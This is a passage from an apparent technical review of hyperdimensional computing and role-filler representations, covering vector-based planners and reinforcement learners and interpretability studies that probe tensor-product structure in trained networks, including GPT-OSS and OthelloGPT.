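In a test on a random network of 32 nodes, the planner used vectors of 1,000 components and learned from 200 random walks. It needed 3.480 moves on average to reach a randomly chosen goal, compared with 3.401 for the shortest possible paths. When the goal changes, the planner can continue immediately without new learning or search.

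In that test, every direction of every connection had its own action vector. Each action was therefore available at only one node, so the order of actions causes no problems. But the model cannot infer anything about an untried connection. On a rectangular grid, Stöckl and colleagues used the same four actions at every square. After 22 walks of three steps each, the model found shortest paths that included moves it had never tried from those squares. In one example, three of the four moves were new.

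This simpler model, published two years earlier, shows the same kind of generalisation as the grid-world experiment and would have been a more demanding baseline than the feedforward networks. It also avoids the problem of walls, but only because a separate module, supplied from outside, gives the planner the available moves. *Mapless mobile robot navigation at the edge using self-supervised cognitive map learners* adapts the method to a mobile robot and adds a preference for exploring unvisited places.

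In *Assembling Modular, Hierarchical Cognitive Map Learners with Hyperdimensional Computing*, McDonald and Dematteo (2024) represented states as MAP hypervectors. They tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves rings between three pegs without ever placing a larger ring on a smaller one. The three-ring version has 27 legal arrangements and 78 legal moves. They gave each arrangement a random hypervector of 1,000 components and calculated each move's vector as the difference between two arrangements' vectors. The system cleans up the current state at every step to prevent drift.

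In this version, the designers supply all 78 moves, so nothing is left to generalise. The system uses addition to predict the result of a move and binding to store what to do next. In one arrangement, a single hypervector stores the seven-move solution as a sum of bound pairs, such as "the small ring has moved to peg 2" bound to "move the medium ring to peg 3". Separate modules for the three rings look up their next move in this hypervector.

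In *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to imagined action sequences. Their model uses its own predictions in place of observations and adds noise to the choice of action, so repeated runs propose different routes to the goal. They tested it on a puzzle that involves dividing a silhouette into building blocks. After training on silhouettes of five blocks, the model solved nearly all silhouettes of eight blocks after a few attempts.

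The puzzle suits a model based on addition because removing two blocks leaves the same silhouette whichever goes first, and putting a block back is the exact opposite of removing it. Lin and colleagues were therefore able to build new silhouettes without further training by reversing the vectors for removal. They also note that escaping a U-shaped obstacle may require a lot of noise, because the direct line to the goal leads into the obstacle.

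### Predicting by recall

Kanerva proposes learning a world model from stored experience, without any formula for transitions. The system combines what it senses and does at each moment into one hypervector. It stores its history as a linked list in sparse distributed memory, with each moment's vector serving as the address for the next. When a similar moment occurs, the system retrieves what followed the earlier one. It can compare this prediction with what happens and treat a mismatch as a sign of something unusual.

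This handles walls and turns because the memory records what followed each moment. But it can only predict from moments that resemble earlier ones. If squares have unrelated vectors, having stepped right elsewhere does not help the agent predict the result of its first step right from D4. If the same moment has had several different outcomes, the memory returns a blend of them. Kanerva outlined the architecture in 1988 and returned to it in the 2026 paper, which still presents it as a proposal and reports no experiment in which an agent uses it to act.

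### Choosing actions without predicting them

Most work on hyperdimensional agents uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. These systems usually learn which action is best in a given state, not what the action will do. QHD, for example, stores a hypervector for each action and uses it to estimate future reward. Others apply similar methods to continuous control and robot navigation.

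*Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (Masukawa, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns preferences for actions directly. A fixed random encoder turns each observation into a hypervector, and the agent prefers the action whose hypervector is most similar to it. If an action turns out better than expected, the system adds the encoded observation to that action's vector and subtracts it from the others in proportion to their current probabilities. It then scales every action vector back to length 1. Masukawa and colleagues prove that the addition and subtraction, known as bundling, is exactly the standard policy-gradient update, which adjusts an agent's choices to increase its expected reward.

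On two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum, the new method learned much faster than a small neural network and a linear model. On a third, landing a spacecraft, all the methods reached similar final performance. In small grid rooms where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, QHD collapsed or learned almost nothing, while the new method remained competitive.

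Performance depended heavily on the encoder. In simulated control of a building in a hot, dry climate, the average reward per step was −7.89 with an FHRR encoder and −40.36 with a simpler one, compared with −13.41 for the neural network. Another encoder did best in that climate but failed on the larger room with a key and a door.

The action vectors also tolerate damage well. For vectors of +1 and −1, scaled to length 1, Masukawa and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing a different action after random sign flips is at most

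2A e^(−D(1 − 2p)²Δ²/8)

where A is the number of actions, p is the share of flipped signs, and Δ is the gap in similarity between the best action and the next. With four actions, 10,000 components, 10 percent of signs flipped and a gap of 0.1, this is below 0.3 percent. With a gap of 0.05, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

Such an agent cannot predict what would happen if it turned left, and it generally has to learn new preferences for a new goal. An agent with a world model can reuse the same predictions for any goal. The next table shows how the two kinds of system differ.

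| System | Predicts the next state? | Role of the action vector | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues' grid-world model | yes | bound to the state | three feedforward networks |
| Stöckl and colleagues' cognitive map learner | yes | added to the state | shortest-path search |
| McDonald and Dematteo's puzzle solver | yes, for supplied moves | added to the state | other arrangements of the same modules |
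| Lin and colleagues' generative version | yes, over imagined sequences | added to the state | path search, a deep reinforcement learner, model-predictive control |
| Kanerva's linked memory | yes, by recall | part of the stored moment | no experiment |
| Masukawa and colleagues' policy | no | compared with the state | small neural and linear models, QHD |

None of these comparisons includes a current neural world model. The closest is by Lin and colleagues, whose model solved more silhouettes than either a deep reinforcement learner or model-predictive control, which searches over possible action sequences, when each method had fewer than 20 attempts. But this comparison tested planning on one puzzle, not prediction of a complex environment.

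Current neural models work on much richer input. *StateCraft* (2026), for example, generates video frame by frame from the previous frames and the current action. It also keeps an abstract record of the components on a screen. After each action, a small pretrained vision-language model predicts which parts of the record change, and the video model uses the updated record to generate the next frame. A program can update a hypervector scene in a similar way, by replacing one bound pair and leaving the rest unchanged. But the grid-world model starts with a separate label for each of its 100 states. To compete on video, it would first need an encoder that turns images into state vectors and meets the binding condition, including in states where an action has no effect.

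## Do ordinary trained networks already represent structure in this way?

The grid-world model learned its vectors from examples, but its designers chose the operation that combines them. Most neural networks have no binding operation. A language model still distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", so its internal vectors must somehow record who is chasing whom.

Smolensky suggested in 1990 that networks might learn tensor product representations (TPRs) by themselves, but he thought the networks of the time were too weak to learn representations of language. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested the idea on modern networks in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026).

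### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Their method, DISCOVER, tries to replace a network's internal vectors with the output of a role–filler equation. One of their test networks reverses lists of letters. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list such as Q M Z into a single vector, and its second half, the decoder, turns that vector into Z M Q. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be their positions.
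2. They give each filler and each role a vector of adjustable numbers and combine these into E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. The matrix W converts the outer-product table into a vector as long as the network's own, and b is a constant vector.
3. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until E is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for the same list.
4. They give E to the decoder in place of the encoder's vector and count how often the decoder still produces the entire correct answer.

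Fitting a sum of role-filler vectors to a trained network's encodings doesn't change the network. The sum may not fit, because it puts strong constraints on the encodings. For example, let E(x) be the network's encoding of the sequence x. If roles are positions counted from the left, then E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) must equal E(V M Z), because the terms for Q and S cancel. Nothing built into an ordinary network makes it obey this rule.

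McCoy and colleagues compared five ways of assigning roles. A letter's role could be its position from the left, from the right, or both, or it could be the letters immediately before and after it. In the fifth, all letters shared one role, so the equation recorded which letters were present but not their order.

In each of ten trained copies of the list-reversing network, the decoder gave the right answer at least 99.98 percent of the time when the role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right. Using only the position from the right worked nearly as well, but using only the position from the left worked poorly. This makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first.

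The researchers then tested four kinds of network on copying, reversing and interleaving lists of up to six letters. Two of the four were transformers, the design behind most language models. Roles that combined both positions gave a mean accuracy above 99 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3 percent in the other. Roles based on neighbouring letters fitted worse in every combination, even though there are 729 of them compared with 21 for the combined positions, so having many adjustable numbers does not alone explain the success.

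Input order also mattered much less when the task did not depend on it. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, the equation without positions already fitted reasonably well.

### What a full stop contains

Language models are harder to test because they represent a sentence with many vectors rather than one. They split text into tokens (mostly words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and compute a vector for every token in every layer. Each vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the full stop is the first place where a model can gather information about the whole sentence.

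McCoy and colleagues examined the vectors for the full stop in seven openly available models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. They first trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. It was always right on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reconstructed more than 85 percent of noun lists and more than half of a set of complex sentences word for word.

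They then gave this network the equation's output instead of the real vectors. With subject, verb and object as roles, it still reconstructed every simple sentence. For lists, roles that combined both positions worked about as well as the real vectors. For complex sentences, word positions worked much better than grammatical roles, even when the reconstructing network had to produce a grammatical analysis. The full stop's vector therefore seems to store mainly word order.

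On complex sentences, the equation's vectors often worked better than the real ones they imitated. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the network reconstructed 71 percent of sentences from the real vectors and 96 percent from the equation's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and the equation's vectors a clean one. However, the comparison somewhat favors the equation, because the equation receives the correct words and positions as input. Its vectors can therefore include a word that the language model's own vector has lost.

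### Replacing the input vectors of a whole model

The reconstruction test shows that a new network can use the structure, but not that the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS. They replaced the model's vectors for every token of the problem, in all 25 layers, and let it write its answer. They kept the original vectors only for the instructions and worked examples, which were the same for every problem.

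In three of the six tasks, the model had to calculate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, draw conclusions from two premises, or predict the output of short Python programs. In the other three, it had to rewrite a sentence in the passive voice, in the present tense, or as a question.

The best roles described positions in the structure of each task. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" holds three role-filler pairs, whose fillers are "the", "spy" and "helped". Each role combines the position of the filler with that of the current token, so "spy" has one role in the vector for "helped" and another in the vector for "poet". This requires many roles, from 185 for arithmetic to 3,771 for code.

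With these roles, GPT-OSS remained almost as accurate as before. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The model's normal accuracy was 76 percent on the logic task, 94 percent on passives and above 96 percent on the other four.

However, the equation has many adjustable weights. Its table has 100 × 50 entries and each GPT-OSS vector has 2,880 numbers, so W alone contains 14.4 million weights per layer. That can be enough to learn a separate, arbitrary vector for every role–filler pair. McCoy and colleagues showed this problem with an artificial encoder that assigned a random vector to each pair. DISCOVER fitted the encoder well even though its vectors for "C in first place" and "C in third place" were unrelated.

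A good fit therefore shows that the vectors behave like sums of pairs, but not that each pair combines a reusable role with a reusable filler. McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the model responds to changes in a single pair and whether the pairs share parts.

### Moving a word to another role

In the first test, the researchers edited one pair at a time. If the vectors are sums of pairs, then subtracting "Z in third place" from the vector for Q M Z and adding "U in third place" should give the vector for Q M U. Similarly, subtracting "polite" as a description of the object and adding it as a description of the subject should turn the vector for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the vector for "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

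They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. On average, the model gave the answer that fitted the edited problem 90.3 percent of the time. The table gives some of the results.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
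| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the actor" from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a clause such as "who helped the doctor" from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. The researchers made such edits by changing the vectors of the number and all later tokens, which also contain information about it. When they edited only the changed token's vector, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but moving one to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mainly in the word's own vector and its role across the vectors for the rest of the sentence.

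Moving a word changes both its grammatical role and its position, so McCoy and colleagues tested whether the edits affected only word order. For example, in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change is different in each sentence. If the edits affected only word order, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other.

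For sentences like these, the right edit worked at least 94 percent of the time and the wrong one at most 7 percent. For sentences with a "who" clause, the wrong edit worked up to 61 percent of the time, so word order still has considerable influence there.

### Pairs the equation has never seen

The second test checks whether the pairs are arbitrary. McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to lists that left out certain combinations, such as C in third place, but included C in other places and other letters in third place. They then tested it on lists with the missing combinations. The equation can predict the vector for a new pair if the network builds each pair from a shared vector for the letter and a shared vector for the place, but not if the pairs are arbitrary.

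The baseline was the best possible guess. If a list has n unseen pairs, someone who knows the n missing letters but not their places will arrange them correctly one time in n!, or one in 24 for four pairs. The equation did much better than this baseline for nearly all the small networks and for the middle-layer full-stop vectors of all seven language models. It failed completely on the artificial encoder with arbitrary pairs, as it should.

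On GPT-OSS, the method clearly beat the guess in five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic. When the researchers were tuning the method on arithmetic problems with two unseen pairs, it got 43 percent right and the guess got 50 percent. Noise could explain this, but the evidence that GPT-OSS combines numbers and positions systematically is weaker than the evidence for words.

The method also needed a penalty that pushed the equation to use fewer dimensions. In a tuning test on three language models, it got 86 to 90 percent of the examples with five unseen pairs right with the penalty and none right without it. This does not undermine the result, because without the penalty the equation can fit every pair separately instead of using the shared parts, even when they exist.

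This is the best evidence that the networks combine roles and fillers systematically, but it does not show that they can handle new combinations, because the researchers left the pairs out only when fitting the equation, not when training the networks. In earlier experiments by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

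McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for the combinations in the training data. In Word2Vec, for example, if "queen" never occurred in the training text, training would not move its vector to the position given by "king" − "man" + "woman".

This limits what we can conclude from the results about systematicity, the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks could not explain. McCoy and colleagues adopt Smolensky's 1988 middle position that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them.

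### Why analogies and linear probes work

Role–filler structure would also explain some earlier findings about trained networks. Suppose two sentences differ only in their subject, which is "chef" in the first and "actor" in the second. If their vectors are TPRs, subtracting the second from the first cancels all the other terms and leaves W((f_chef − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject). The same change of subject in any other sentence shifts its vector by the same amount, which is why adding offsets can solve analogies.

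In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested this on small networks that copy or reverse sequences. Adding offsets found the right sequence 99.2 percent of the time. Unlike most word-analogy tests, theirs allowed the sequences in the question as possible answers.

Zhang and McCoy give a similar explanation for linear probes, which predict a property of the input from weighted sums of a vector's components. A probe that finds the subject of a sentence does the same calculation as unbinding the subject role. They built probes directly from their fitted equations, and these performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

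The equation fitted language models less closely than other networks. It explained over 90 percent of the variance in the vectors of three models designed to represent whole sentences, but could only be guaranteed to explain at least 60 percent for three language models. Some of the unexplained variance may be unrelated to the sentence's structure. Still, a model can behave correctly with replacement vectors that omit much of what its own vectors contain.

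### The Othello board

Language models show that training can produce role–filler structure for text. OthelloGPT, a network trained on the board game Othello, offers a test closer to world models. In Othello, players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board, and a move flips any opposing pieces trapped between two of the player's own. OthelloGPT learned to predict which moves were legal from 20 million games, written as lists of moves such as "D3, E3", without being given the board or the rules.

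Kenneth Li and others reported in 2022 that the internal vectors of Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, encode the state of the board. Neel Nanda and others found a year later that a linear probe can recover this state if it labels each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as empty, black or white. The probe has separate weights for each of the 192 combinations of 64 squares and three labels, so it treats "D4 is empty" and "D5 is empty" as unrelated facts.

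In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that treats the squares as roles and the three labels, which they call colours, as fillers. The probe converts the network's 512-component vector into a matrix B, then scores colour c on square s as rₛᵀBf_c, where rₛ is a vector of 52 numbers for the square and f_c is a vector of two numbers for the colour. It recovers the board with 99 percent accuracy, the same as the linear probe, but uses 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

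Most of this saving does not depend on any structure in the network. A probe that chooses among three colours needs only the differences between their scores, so two sets of weights per square are enough, which reduces the total from 98,304 weights to 65,536. The rest comes from representing 64 squares with 52 numbers each.

Lee and colleagues also trained their probe on artificial vectors, in which each combination of square and colour had its own random code. It again reached 99 percent accuracy, so the high accuracy is not evidence of shared structure either. OthelloGPT differed from the artificial version in how its square vectors were arranged. For a typical square, about 60 percent of the most similar vectors belonged to squares next to it on the board, far more than in the artificial version. Row and column distances between squares explained 54 percent of the variance in the similarities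 between their vectors, compared with 24 percent for the random codes.

Lee and colleagues also edited OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board, changing the colour of one or more squares in 1,000 test positions, and checked whether the network then predicted the moves that would be legal on the new board. It did so with almost no errors, which confirms that it uses this representation to predict moves. The linear probe's edits worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one description of the representation over the other.

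Lee and colleagues conclude only that the 192 directions share a structure that a role–filler probe can describe. They do not claim that OthelloGPT itself uses tensor products or has separate parts for squares and colours.

### Translating a language model's vectors into hypervectors

DISCOVER uses roles and fillers to approximate a network's vectors. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, training a second network to translate a language model's vectors into MAP hypervectors with 4,096 components. A program can then query these hypervectors by unbinding.

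The main test uses analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", with the last word missing. The second network is trained to convert the language model's state at that point into Denmark ∘ krone + Mexico ∘ peso. Unbinding Mexico and searching a codebook of 2,996 concepts should then give peso. Across six language models with between 355 million and 109 billion parameters, the method found the missing word 83 percent of the time on average. The best model predicted the right word as its first choice only 48 percent of the time.

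Bronzini and colleagues interpret this gap as information that the models contain but do not output. But the second network has at least 55 million parameters and saw the same word pairs during training, in a different sentence format, so it could have learned to pair Mexico with the peso itself. Scrambling the language model's vectors made the translations much worse, which shows that the method uses information from the model. However, that information might only be that the question is about Mexico and currencies.

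On average across two of the models, the method found no concepts for 89.5 percent of mathematical analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to". The language models may not represent these concepts, or the translation may miss them.

In a second test, Bronzini and colleagues compared the concepts they found in Llama 3.1 before and after it answered each of 10,000 questions about short texts. Concepts related to the question became 4.8 percent less prominent overall, and 8.0 percent less prominent when the answer was wrong. They suggest that the model may make mistakes because it loses track of the question, but the supporting correlation is weak, at 0.2. This test also used bundles without binding, so it doesn't show whether the model represents roles.

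The main weakness of this work as a test of whether language models bind is that the second network learns to produce bound vectors whatever form the information originally had. The main method also translates in only one direction, so it cannot test whether changing a bound pair would change the model's answer, though Bronzini and colleagues used a separate two-way version to steer a model's output text.

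### Attention as unbinding

None of these methods explains how a transformer would retrieve a filler. One candidate is attention, the operation that lets each token use information from earlier ones. An attention head computes a key k and a value v for every token. The current token also has a query q, which the head compares with each key. Leaving out one step, the result is the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query:

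Σⱼ (kⱼ · q)vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ)q

The right-hand side is the formula for unbinding q from a TPR whose roles are the keys and whose fillers are the values. The missing step, softmax, turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1 and gives the best matches most of the weight.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) develops this interpretation, which works best when the keys are nearly orthogonal and each query matches only a few of them. In real models, keys overlap, many heads have several functions, and attention often spreads over many tokens. Dhayalkar attributes some reasoning errors, such as confusing two variables, to these conditions. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, so it is unclear how many errors they explain.

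Unlike the schemes in earlier sections, attention keeps the key and value of every token separate, so it does not have to recover a filler from a sum of many items. A longer text adds more keys and values. Crosstalk becomes a concern only afterwards, when the results from many heads and layers add up in the same vector.

Other researchers have studied how language models keep track of facts in a text, such as "Ann has the cup, Bob has the plate and Cal has the spoon". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2024 that models add matching label vectors to items that belong together, such as Bob and the plate. Qin Dai and others found evidence the same year that models use an item's position in the list. To answer what Bob has, a model would identify Bob as part of the second pair and then retrieve the object from that pair.

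*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how this positional mechanism fails as the number of groups grows, and proposes two others. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the name "Bob" itself to find the plate. In the reflexive mechanism, the model uses a pointer that comes from the plate and leads back to it. This pointer no longer works if researchers transfer it to a text without a plate.

The first two mechanisms fit a role–filler description, with the group number or the name "Bob" as the role. The reflexive mechanism fits less well because it points to an item without pairing it with anything else. A model could use all three, so role–filler structure in its vectors does not show that it retrieves every fact by unbinding.

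### What kind of structure is it?

The DISCOVER results do not show that trained networks use any particular scheme from hyperdimensional computing. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major schemes are special cases of their equation, given a suitable W and suitable role and filler vectors, so a good fit is consistent with any of them.

Training gives related items related vectors, as with neighbouring squares in OthelloGPT, and the results do not suggest that networks use random codes. Because the capacity formulas assume independent random vectors, they do not directly predict how much a language model's vector can hold.

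Another limitation is that, in all the main tests, the researchers chose the roles before fitting the equation. A good fit shows that the chosen roles contain enough information, but the network may use fewer roles. For example, an equation that uses positions from both ends will also fit a network that uses only positions from the left, because the equation doesn't have to use the extra information. Paul Soulos and others developed a version of the method that finds roles automatically, but the language-model experiments did not use it.

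The tasks also used sentences built from templates, and a short conventional program could solve them perfectly. It is harder to say what the roles and fillers would be in ordinary writing, where meaning depends heavily on context. The full replacement test covered only GPT-OSS-20b, which is much smaller and less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

Finally, DISCOVER describes the vectors but not how the network produces them. GPT-OSS does not compute outer products of role and filler vectors as a separate step, and McCoy and colleagues leave open how its layers reach an equivalent result.

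### Is it still worth building binding in?

If ordinary training already produces approximate role–filler structure, designers do not need to add a binding operation just so that a network can represent who did what to whom. OthelloGPT also learned a usable representation of the game board without the special losses used to train the grid-world model.

An Othello move flips different pieces in different positions, so no single action vector could predict its effect by binding. The grid-world model therefore could not predict such changes, but a network with many layers can, because it can calculate a different update for each board. For world models, this makes built-in binding more promising as a way to represent states than as a general way to predict what actions do.

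The remaining arguments for building in binding concern new combinations, small amounts of data and exactness. OthelloGPT was trained on 20 million games, while the grid-world model learned from 320 transitions, though its world was far simpler. With built-in binding, a new filler works in every role immediately, whereas trained networks can fail on combinations they have not seen. A designer also knows the codebook in advance, so does not have to guess which roles a network has learned.

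Several research groups have built TPRs into neural networks, and Lee and colleagues cite improvements in mathematics and text summarisation. Dhayalkar proposes adding attention heads that bind and unbind explicitly, a separate memory for hypervectors, and training penalties that keep role vectors apart, but has not tested these ideas.

The DISCOVER and Othello experiments examine only networks without built-in binding, so they cannot show how much built-in binding would help. A fair test would be to train two networks of the same size on the same data, one with built-in binding and one without, and compare them on role–filler combinations absent from the training data.
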